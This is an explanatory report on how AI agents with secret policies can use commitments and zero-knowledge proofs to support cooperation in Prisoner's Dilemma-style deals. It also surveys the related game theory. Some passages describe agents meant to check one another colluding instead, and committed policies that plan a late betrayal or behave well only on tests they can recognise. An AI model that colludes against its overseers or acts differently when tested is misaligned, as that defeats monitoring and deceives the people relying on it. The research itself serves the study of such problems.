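# Proving that a move came from a hidden, committed policy

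## The cooperator's problem and the cryptographic tools

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into a move. In an AI agent, the policy is usually a neural network with fixed weights, which the owner often keeps secret. Cryptography lets the owner show that the agent follows one fixed policy without revealing it. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the policy and conceals it. With each move, the agent then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy produced the move. The proof reveals nothing else, and checking it doesn't require trusting a special chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same arrangement for AI services, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

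The customer of an AI service mostly wants to know which model answered. A player in a strategic game also wants grounds to expect cooperation, and it is less clear that commitments and proofs can provide them. A defector can commit to its policy as easily as a cooperator can, and its proofs will be just as valid.

### One deal between strangers

Suppose two firms each send a software agent to carry out a single exchange. Each agent can cooperate (C) by delivering its goods as agreed, or defect (D) by keeping them and taking the other's. They choose simultaneously and will not meet again. This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below are the traditional ones, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

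| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the payoffs: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

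Suppose one owner has an agent whose policy would cooperate with a suitable partner. If the other side knew this and had a similar policy, both could earn 3. The simplest way to let the other side know is to publish the weights, but they were expensive to train and anyone could then copy them. A rival could also learn from them exactly what the agent accepts as a suitable partner, look for the easiest way to pass as one, then defect and collect the 5.

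### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied the case in which the owners do publish. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions among the devices that can serve as programs.

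The simplest program that achieves cooperation, often called CliqueBot, plays C if the other program's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, with later versions by Rubinstein and by Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz's 2004 paper introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs. A program can hold a description of its own text through a standard trick called quining, so it can make the comparison without infinite regress.

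Two copies of CliqueBot play C against each other and earn 3 each. If one owner submits any other program, its text differs, so the remaining CliqueBot plays D and the new program earns at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair of copies is an equilibrium. No program can earn the temptation payoff of 5 against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot plays C only against its own copies, which also play C. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, but it is no longer the only one.

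CliqueBot is unexploitable, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines as never playing C against an opponent that plays D. But it defects against some programs that would have been good partners. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, is enough to end cooperation. Instead of comparing program texts, later designs search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. This tolerates differences in wording but still requires the other program's code.

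All of this assumes that CliqueBot can see the opponent's code to compare it with its own, and that the code it sees is the code that will choose the opponent's move. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) builds in the second assumption by giving every agent a valid copy of its own source code, which is passed to the opponent under the rules of the game. Outside the theory, nobody enforces such a rule. Two owners might exchange short fingerprints of their programs to check whether the texts match, but an owner could send CliqueBot's fingerprint and run a program that always defects.

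Visibility can also leave a policy open to exploitation. CliqueBot loses nothing when others read it, because only a cooperator can pass its test. Policies with softer tests are more exposed, and a program that cooperates with everyone is the most exposed. Barasz and colleagues construct a program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. PrudentBot's designers regard this as an improvement on an earlier program that did not exploit the cooperator.

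In practice, players usually know something about each other, but not each other's full code. They may be able to query a deployed model, or know which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues describe such cases with transparency maps, functions that specify what one player's program learns about the other's. A commitment with proofs attached gives an unusual kind of partial view, in which the other player sees none of the policy's text but can be sure that a particular move came from it.

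### Fixing the policy without showing it

A toy policy makes the tools easier to follow. The agent looks up how many earlier deals the partner has kept, on a public record, and decides in three lines:

```
n = number of deals the partner has kept
if n is at least 20: play C
otherwise: play D
```

The number 20 is the secret. A rival who knew it could keep twenty trivial deals and cheat on the first large one.

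To commit to this policy, the owner draws a long random string *r*, the salt, and joins it to the text of the policy *p*. The owner then applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The result is the commitment, *c* = Com(*p*; *r*). The owner publishes *c* and keeps *p* and *r* secret. To open the commitment, the owner reveals *p* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*.

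Two properties make *c* useful. Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues, in *Proposal: Commit-and-Prove Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems and Extensions*, define them as follows:

- **Binding:** no efficient algorithm can produce one commitment together with two different values that both pass as its contents, except with negligible probability, that is, a probability too small for any feasible number of attempts to matter.
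- **Hiding:** for any two values, the commitments to one are distributed almost exactly like the commitments to the other, so that *c* gives no useful hint about which value is inside.

In the toy case, binding stops the owner from claiming after a dispute that the threshold had been 50 all along, because that would require a second text and salt with the same hash. Hiding depends on the salt. Without it, a rival who guessed the general form of the policy could write out the thousand versions with thresholds from 1 to 1,000, hash each one and look for *c* in the list, all in well under a second. With a salt of 256 random bits, the rival would have to guess the salt too. Nobody can guess the weights of a large neural network in this way, but an unsalted hash would still let a rival confirm a suspicion, such as that the secret policy is an unmodified copy of a well-known open model.

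The owner has to publish *c* before it learns what situation the agent will face. Otherwise it could see the situation first and then commit to a policy that gives the answer it wants.

### Proving a move without opening the commitment

When the time comes, the partner's record shows 34 kept deals and the agent plays C. The owner could now open the commitment and let the other player rerun the policy, which would be a complete check. *zkComposer* (2026), which deals with proofs for neural networks, similarly notes that anyone who has a model's weights can repeat the computation and validate the answer. But opening the commitment would also reveal the secret policy.

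A zero-knowledge proof avoids the disclosure. The cooperating agent is the prover, and the other player is the verifier. ZKProof (2022), a community effort to standardise these proofs, gives the example of a person who must show that they are an adult. The person holds a birth certificate with an authority's digital signature, and proves that they have such a certificate with an early enough birth date, without revealing the date. The secret data that makes the statement true is called the witness. In the toy example, the witness is the three-line text and the salt.

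Such a proof system must be complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has at most a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. The system is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator, an algorithm that controls the system's set-up but does not have the secret witness, that can produce proofs nobody can tell from real ones. Since the simulator never had the witness, its proofs cannot reveal it, and neither can the real proofs that look the same.

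The zero-knowledge property covers only the proof, so each move still reveals a little about the policy, as it would without cryptography. If the verifier knows that the policy is some threshold rule and sees C at 34 kept deals, it can infer that the threshold is at most 34. Seeing D at 12 in another deal would narrow the range to between 13 and 34.

Proofs without zero knowledge can leak much more. *Sable* (2026) presents a system of this kind for proving the inference of language models whose weights are already public. It calculates that if someone used the system with closed weights, about 20,000 proofs would reveal those weights. An agent that makes thousands of moves a day would reach that number quickly.

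It is now possible to write down exactly what the agent proves. The public values are the commitment *c*, the input *x* and the move *a*. The secret values are the policy *p* and the salt *r*. The relation between them is

> *R* = { ((*c*, *x*, *a*), (*p*, *r*)) : *c* = Com(*p*; *r*) and *a* = *p*(*x*) }

and an accepted proof shows that the prover knows a *p* and an *r* for which both equations hold. The first equation ties the proof to the published commitment, the second ties the move to the policy. Cryptographers call a scheme of this type commit-and-prove. Benarroch and colleagues date the approach to work by Kilian in 1989 and by Canetti and others in 2002, and they point out a feature that suits the cooperator well: the owner can publish the commitment first and settle later which statements to prove about its contents, even with a different proof system for each.

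The proof must show that the owner knows a suitable policy *p*, because a proof that one merely exists would tell the verifier nothing about the owner's actual policy. A hash function maps texts of every length to 256 bits, so a vast number of texts share each hash value, although nobody can find even two that do. Among them there is almost certainly a policy that hashes to *c* with some salt and plays *a* on *x*, whatever the owner's actual policy does. The verifier therefore needs a stronger form of soundness called knowledge soundness: for any efficient prover whose proofs pass the check, there is an efficient procedure that can extract a valid witness from that prover. Together with binding, this ensures that all accepted proofs under one commitment concern the same policy. If an owner could prove one move with a policy *p* and the next with a different policy *p′*, both under the same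 *c*, extraction would yield two different openings of *c*, which binding rules out.

For this to be practical, the proof should be small and quick to check. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is both, and a zkSNARK is also zero-knowledge. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, which is the case that matters in practice. Under Benarroch and colleagues' definition, for a fixed security level, the size of the proof may grow only with the logarithm of the size of the witness. A policy with a million times as many weights adds about 20 to the base-2 logarithm. "Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message, so the verifier does not have to be online while the agent computes it. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) add in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that third parties can use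 the same proof to settle a dispute. For example, an arbitrator could check a year later that the agent's move in the deal was the one its policy prescribed.

When the policy is a neural network, its architecture (the layers and their widths) is normally public, and only the weights are secret. In *Hollow-LLM Attack*, Gong, Liu and Li (2026) write the public statement as the architecture, the input, the output and the commitment to the weights. The witness is the opening of that commitment. In the toy policy, the architecture is "play C if *n* is at least *t*" and the only weight is *t* = 20. The prover also has to rewrite the network's computation as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications over a finite field.

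The equation *a* = *p*(*x*) assumes that a policy always gives the same move on the same input, but many game strategies are mixed, and language models usually pick their words at random. Gong and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to make a public, committed random seed part of the computation. The owner should not be able to choose the seed alone, because it could then try seeds until the policy produced the move it wanted, and the proof would still be valid.

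### What an accepted proof leaves open

The relation *R* does not require *p* to be cooperative. An owner can commit to the one-line policy "play D", defect in every deal and attach a valid proof each time. Gong and colleagues call the guarantee commitment-relative, meaning that it ties an output to the weights the owner committed to, not to any outside standard for those weights. In a one-shot game where both sides move at once, the proof arrives with the move, after the other player has chosen. To influence that choice, the cooperator would have to prove a property of its policy beforehand, such as that it plays C with every partner who has kept at least 100 deals. Proving such a property is usually harder than proving a single move.

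The proof also doesn't show that the input *x* is true, because the relation takes *x* as given. Suppose the agent keeps the record of past deals itself. Its owner could enter 3 kept deals when the true number is 34, let the policy answer with D, and correctly prove that the committed policy defects against partners with 3 kept deals. The verifier needs its own reason to believe *x*, which it has if it supplied the input, if both sides can see it, or if someone the verifier trusts has signed it.

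Finally, the proof covers only one move in one channel. An agent can play C with a valid proof while its owner cancels the shipment by telephone or sends a second agent, with no commitment, to undo the deal. The payoffs in the table depend on everything the owner does that affects the exchange, but the relation contains only *c*, *x*, *a* and the secrets behind them. This matters less when a contract or a piece of software executes the move automatically, for example by sending a payment as soon as the proof passes, because the owner then has little opportunity to take a second, unproved action.

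Trusted hardware can replace the proof with an attestation. A chip runs the agent's code in a protected area and signs a certificate identifying exactly which code it is running, which the other player can check before dealing with the agent. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar approach for private AI services. The other player must trust the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

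## What game theory proves about hidden commitments

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a theorem that Tennenholtz proved in 2004 about players whose programs read each other's code in full. A pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some pair of strategies produces it and each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can get when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. In the deal between the two firms, the minimax payoff is 1 for each firm. Mutual cooperation can arise in equilibrium because it gives each firm 3, but an outcome that gives one firm 5 and the other 0 cannot, because 0 is below the minimax payoff.

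When an agent hides its policy, the other side has much less information to base its decisions on. How much cooperation remains depends on what the other side can still learn.

### What one program learns about the other

In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, both players choose from the same finite set of programs. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. The transparency maps τ₁ and τ₂ determine these beliefs. If player 2 submits the program π, player 1's program receives τ₁(π), and τ₂ works the same way for player 2's program. At one extreme, τ₁(π) puts all the probability on π, which is equivalent to giving player 1's program the opponent's code. At the other, τ₁ is constant, so player 1's program receives the same belief whatever player 2 submits.

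The set always includes the programs "play C" and "play D", which ignore their input. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium under every map, because D is the best reply to an opponent that plays D regardless. Whether anything better is possible depends on whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent learns. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ that program might receive and every move *x*, there is a program ρ such that

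- the opponent's program receives the same belief from ρ as from π, and
- ρ plays *x* on the input μ.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which both play C and earn 3. By assumption, player 1 has another program that looks the same to player 2 but plays D given the belief it receives. Player 2's program receives the same input as before and still plays C, so player 1 earns 5 by switching, and the original pair was not an equilibrium. The general argument replaces D with the best reply to the opponent's move. A player who could switch to a best reply unnoticed must already be playing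 one, or the programs would not be in equilibrium. Conversely, constant programs reproduce every pure Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version of the result. A player whose deviations can't be detected plays a best reply in every pure equilibrium, whatever the other player's situation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such player is enough to rule out cooperation, because that player defects and the other then does better with "play D" than with C. So a cooperator gains nothing by making its own policy checkable if its partner's policy stays opaque.

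### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also computed how cooperation changes as programs learn more. They worry that AI agents meant to check one another could collude instead, so cooperation in their game represents collusion and is undesirable, but the mathematics is the same.

They gave the Prisoner's Dilemma the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 and supplied eight programs. Two each play a fixed move. Four simulate the opponent against test programs and respond to how it plays. The other two search for proofs. DupocBot plays C only if it finds a proof that the opponent will play C against it, while CupodBot plays C unless it finds a proof that the opponent will play D.

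The transparency maps spread a program's belief about its opponent over programs similar to the true one. One family of maps treats programs as similar if they make the same moves against most opponents, and the other treats them as similar if their code has a similar structure. The level of transparency, *t*, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, this uncertainty is 3 bits, so *t* = 0.48 means the signal removes about 1.4 bits. A program plays C if it assigns a probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate, so a program with a higher α is more cautious.

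For each α, the researchers raised *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed all the equilibria. Full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels of transparency, and it remained one at every higher level:

| Caution α | Maps based on behaviour | Maps based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
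| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Programs that require certainty (α = 1) need full transparency. In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs spread, every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

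The outcomes of some pairings depend on whether certain proofs are short enough for the programs to find. This is an open question, and the thresholds assume that the proofs are too long. If they are short enough, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The eight programs are also toy examples, and the authors say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

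The experiments also show that the theorem's converse fails. The eight programs all behave differently, so with the behavioural maps each produces a different belief as soon as *t* is above 0, and no player has an undetectable deviation. Yet at α = 0.8 and *t* = 0.47, every equilibrium is still mutual defection, because the programs do not act on evidence that weak. For cooperation, a partner must be able to detect a deviation and have a policy that responds to it.

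### Four ways to use a commitment

The theorem helps determine what a cryptographic commitment can do in the deal with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The analysis of the four arrangements below is this report's own, not a result of Duclaux and colleagues.

Suppose first that each owner publishes only a commitment. Because the commitment is hiding, the string *c* gives the other side no useful information about the policy behind it. Seeing *c* therefore doesn't change the other side's belief, so the transparency map is constant. An owner with a cooperative policy can replace it with "play D", draw a new salt and earn 5 instead of 3 without the other side noticing. Both owners can do this, so both defect and earn 1. Attaching a proof to each move does not change this, because the proof arrives after the other player has chosen.

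The second arrangement adds a proof, sent before play, that the committed policy has a suitable property. A promise to play C has to depend on what the partner proves about its own policy. If a record of at least 100 kept deals were enough to guarantee C, a partner with that record could defect and collect 5.

One way to do this is to give each policy an extra input bit *b*, which is 1 if the partner's proof has passed the check and 0 otherwise. Anyone can recompute *b*, because the proofs are public. The property to prove is that the policy plays C on every input with *b* = 1. Now let both owners submit policies that have this property and play D when *b* = 0. Both proofs pass, both agents play C, and each owner earns 3. An owner who wants to do better has two options:

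- It can switch to another policy with the same property. That policy also plays C here, so the owner still earns 3.
- It can switch to a policy without the property, or withhold its proof. By soundness, it then cannot present an acceptable proof, the partner's policy plays D, and the owner earns at most 1.

Neither option leaves a player better off, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The partner has learned one fact about the policy, and the rest remains secret. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, as it is under every transparency map.

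This argument assumes that the move comes from the committed policy. An owner who proved the property and then sent D by hand would still get a payoff of 5. Software that carries out a move only if it is proved to come from the policy prevents this, provided that the owner's payoff from a rejected move is no more than 3.

The third arrangement uses a deposit to discourage owners from overriding the policy when no software controls their moves. Each owner deposits a sum *d* and gets it back only by proving that its move followed the committed policy. If the policy prescribes C and the owner sends D instead, the owner gains 2 when the other side cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 when it defects (1 instead of 0). If *d* is above 2, the owner loses more than it gains by overriding the policy. The deposit would have to be larger if the enforcer demanded proofs for only a random sample of moves.

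The deposit makes an owner follow the committed policy, whatever that policy is. An owner who commits to "play D" can defect, prove that D was the prescribed move and recover the whole deposit. The owner earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, the same as without a deposit. If owners add only deposits to their commitments, choosing a policy still amounts to choosing a move, and both defect. Deposits become useful when owners also prove the property. An owner who proves the property and then sends D by hand gets 5 − *d*, which is less than 3.

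*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses escrow payments and smart contracts (agreements executed by software on a blockchain) as ways to enforce commitments between agents. It points out that a smart contract cannot enforce terms about the physical world without a reliable digital source of information about it. A contract that holds the firms' deposits could check a proof about the agent's output, but it could not check by itself whether the goods had left the warehouse.

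If the enforcer can tell C from D, the firms don't need a hidden policy. They can agree that whoever plays D forfeits the deposit, and if *d* is above 2, C becomes the better move whatever the other side does. Commitments and proofs improve on this ordinary bond only when the right move depends on circumstances the enforcer cannot judge, or on a rule the owner wants to keep secret.

In the fourth arrangement, the same two agents deal with each other repeatedly under one commitment and prove every move. Repetition can support cooperation without any cryptography. Suppose each deal is followed by another with probability δ, and each agent plays C until the other defects, then plays D from then on. Cooperating in every deal yields 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting now yields 5 once and 1 in each later deal, which averages 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when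 δ is 1/2 or more.

The commitment also shows that all the past moves came from the same policy. Without it, 99 cooperative moves might have come from a policy that the owner replaced this morning. A committed deterministic policy that cooperated on some input must cooperate whenever it receives exactly the same input again. The owner also cannot decide halfway through to exploit a sudden opportunity, unless the policy takes private instructions as part of its input.

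A committed policy can still include a planned betrayal. The policy "play C in rounds 1 to 99 and D in round 100" can be committed in advance, and every one of its moves comes with a valid proof. Suppose the partner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the policy will defect at some point in 100 rounds. If the first defection were equally likely to come in any round, 99 cooperative moves would reduce the chance of a defection in round 100 to about 0.1%. But an owner who plans ahead will choose the last round, or the most valuable one. If the partner knows that any betrayal would come in round 100, the first 99 moves are no evidence against it, and the chance stays at 10%.

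The same weakness affects testing in general. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an opponent sees only how a player's program behaves on a set of tests, the player can deviate undetected on every other input. Tests deter a defector only if its program cannot tell them from the real interaction, and in repeated deals it usually can. Leaving out the round number does not help, because the program can infer the round from the count of kept deals, which rises every round. A policy that receives no history cannot betray its partner late, but it cannot respond to the partner's defections either. The owner can keep the history and rule out late betrayal only by proving a property that also covers the later rounds.

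### One number for how alike two policies are

The property in the second arrangement gave the partner one bit of information about the policy. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study a signal almost as small. Each policy receives one number that measures how different the two policies are. A typical policy plays C if the number is at or below some threshold and D otherwise. With the right measure of difference, such policies can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, much as full transparency can. The result holds even if the number can only be 0 or 1. If the number is always the same, only the equilibria of the underlying game remain, which agrees with the analysis of the bare commitment above.

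When the number is noisy, whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium can depend on the exact payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, the number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. This is an equilibrium with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but not with 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second case, a player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 defects 20% of the time while the other defects only 10% of the time, which raises the first player's average payoff from 3 to 3.08.

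*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* assumes that the number is credible, perhaps because a mediator supplies it. Experiments with language models show why that assumption is needed. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with scores from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. In later tests, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A defector who could forge a score of 100% would get the temptation payoff against most of these models. Cryptography would have to supply an unforgeable number, computed from the committed policies without revealing them.

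### Revealing information on condition that the other side does

Besides a hidden policy, players often have other private information, such as their costs or strength, which can prevent agreement even when both sides can commit themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the brink of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that country 2 will reject if its army is strong, which leads to war.

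Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it would attack by surprise only if it knew where to strike. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though evidence that could have prevented it exists. An owner who publishes a cooperative policy faces a similar danger.

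DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that decides both what to disclose and what to do, depending on the other players' devices. In the equilibrium they construct, the devices work as follows:

1. Each device checks whether the others are the agreed ones.
2. If they are, all the players disclose their private information to one another and play the agreed moves.
3. If one player has submitted a different device, the others disclose nothing to that player. They share their information among themselves and play the moves that hold the deviator's expected payoff down as far as possible.

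In the example, country 2 lets a device in only if the device has committed country 1 to a fair division and to not launching a surprise attack.

The theorem is that the equilibrium payoffs of such games are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's private information, produces them. They are interim individually rational if each player, knowing only its own information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. Every efficient outcome that meets this second condition is therefore an equilibrium outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off.

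An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covered players who can make conditional commitments but cannot disclose verifiable information. It also required incentive compatibility, meaning that no player can gain by misreporting its private information. In some classic bargaining problems, no outcome is both efficient and incentive compatible. Verified disclosure removes this requirement because a player can no longer misreport.

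The devices in the theorem recognise only exact copies of the agreed ones, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more tolerant version, in which programs simulate one another and cooperate if the others disclose and cooperate in the simulation. Each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating further, which keeps the simulations from going on forever. The programs coordinate this through a shared random signal. It makes them slightly exploitable. The gain from deviating is at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *u* = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.10.

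The authors name two practical obstacles. A player has to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour, and sharing the code may reveal its private information before the other side has disclosed anything. A proof of each move would deal with the first obstacle. For the second, they suggest secure multi-party computation, in which parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. They also propose that copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on information that another agent's device refused to disclose.

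In the war example, Country 2 could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its army is strong without revealing where its weak point is. It would then have no reason to make the disclosure conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider this kind of partial disclosure and find that it is enough for efficiency under some conditions but not in general.

### Promises that others check after play

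Some promises can be checked without seeing the policy. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call a commitment ex post verifiable if the other players or an outside observer can tell from the play of the game whether the player kept it. Courts can enforce such promises, as can the threat of a lost reputation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that almost any external enforcement requires promises that are checkable in this way.

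They ask when these promises can produce a safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to the game that leaves no player worse off, whatever the outcome of the original game would have been, and makes at least one player better off in some possible outcome. Their results do not depend on predicting which equilibrium the players would choose. They assume that players never use a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that players play two games with the same structure in the same way.

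The simplest promise is disarmament, in which a player promises not to use certain moves and observers later check that it didn't. In the deal between the two firms, each could promise not to play D if the other does the same. That leaves only mutual cooperation, so both earn 3 instead of 1. In general, deciding whether any disarmament gives a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large game efficiently.

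In the second type of promise, the players settle the matter through a token game. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can press its claim by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. The countries could also claim more territory, but by default neither would, because that is always the worse choice.

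Before acting, the countries write their choices down in secret and reveal them together. They have already agreed what each pair of choices will lead to, which in some cases is a lottery over outcomes of the real dispute. For example, if one country wrote "navy" and the other wrote "announcement", a lottery decides which country claims the full seaway with its navy and which claims it by announcement. The country that uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. The country that wrote "navy" has a 2/3 chance of being the one that uses its navy, so its expected payoff is 5 and the other country's is 2.

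The agreement turns every payoff *v* in the original dispute into 0.6*v* + 2:

| Choices | Original dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

An even lottery between two announcements and two navies gives each country the −4 in the last row. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 there, which does not fit their formula. With −4, the token game has the same structure as the original, so by assumption the countries make the same choices in it. Whatever those choices are, neither country is worse off in expectation. Cryptographic commitments can replace the slips of paper, and cryptographic coin flipping can run the lottery. Afterwards, observers check the opened choices, the lottery result and the moves that followed. For token games with lotteries, Sauerberg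 and Oesterheld show that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

The third type of promise depends on a player's default, the move it would have made without any agreement. Players reveal their defaults and promise to replace each combination of defaults with an outcome at least as good for everyone. If all players can do this credibly, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever at least one possible default outcome could be made better for some player without making it worse for another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players would replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. If only one player can reveal its default, deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is NP-hard.

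Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that revealing a default credibly is a strong assumption. An owner with a hidden policy could help meet it by committing to the policy before anyone proposes an agreement, and later proving which move the policy prescribes in the original game. The commitment has to come first because an owner who chose the policy after seeing the proposal could pick whichever default the agreement rewards most.

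## What protocol theory proves: committing to a hidden rule and proving each use of it

The game-theoretic results assume that an owner can fix a hidden policy, prove a property of it, and later prove that a move came from it. The closest complete theory of how to do this comes from economics. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how a seller can commit to a secret selling rule, prove that it has the promised properties, and run it without ever disclosing it.

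Economists call such a rule a mechanism. It takes the buyers' reports of how much they value the goods and determines who gets what and at what price. Sellers normally announce the mechanism in advance so buyers can inspect it and notice any departure from it. But the announcement can give away trade secrets. A buyer who knows how the seller estimates demand can work backwards from the most profitable price to the seller's costs.

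The seller could instead leave the rule with a trusted intermediary. Goethe did this when he offered a poem to his publisher, but the lawyer who held his secret minimum price leaked it, so the publisher could bid exactly that much. Canetti and colleagues use cryptography in place of the trusted intermediary.

### A hidden price

Their simplest example has one item and one buyer. The seller commits to a secret price, and the buyer then states a value. If the value is at least as high as the price, the seller reveals the price and the sale goes ahead. Otherwise the buyer should learn only that the price was higher than the stated value.

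Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 and the seller chooses 5, which is 101 in binary. The seller commits to each bit separately, using two public numbers *g* and *h* drawn at random from a large group of numbers under multiplication modulo a prime. For each bit, the seller draws a secret exponent *e* and publishes *g*ᵉ if the bit is 0 or *h*ᵉ if the bit is 1. Either way, the result is a uniformly random element of the group, so it reveals nothing about the bit. To open the same commitment as both 0 and 1, the seller would have to know which power of *g* equals *h*. Finding that power is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve for a large enough group.

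Now the buyer states a value of 2, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 3. A three-bit number is at least 3 exactly when

- its first or second bit is 1, and
- its first or third bit is 1.

The seller therefore proves that it knows an exponent to base *h* for the first or second commitment, and does the same for the first or third. The buyer doesn't learn which exponents the seller knows.

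These proofs build on Schnorr's protocol for proving that one knows a secret exponent. A small example works modulo 23, with base 2 and public value 13. The secret exponent is 7, because 2⁷ = 128, which leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23. Arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 11.

1. The prover draws a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
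3. The prover multiplies the secret by the challenge and adds its random number: 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. It sends 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ modulo 23. Both are 8.

The random number 4 masks the secret in the reply. A prover that could answer two different challenges after the same first message could calculate the secret from the two answers. A prover that doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and guesses correctly with probability 1/11 here and negligible probability in a large group. To prove knowledge of one exponent out of several, the prover runs a copy of the protocol for each and chooses how to split the verifier's challenge among them, which lets it fake every copy except one. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of its own earlier messages.

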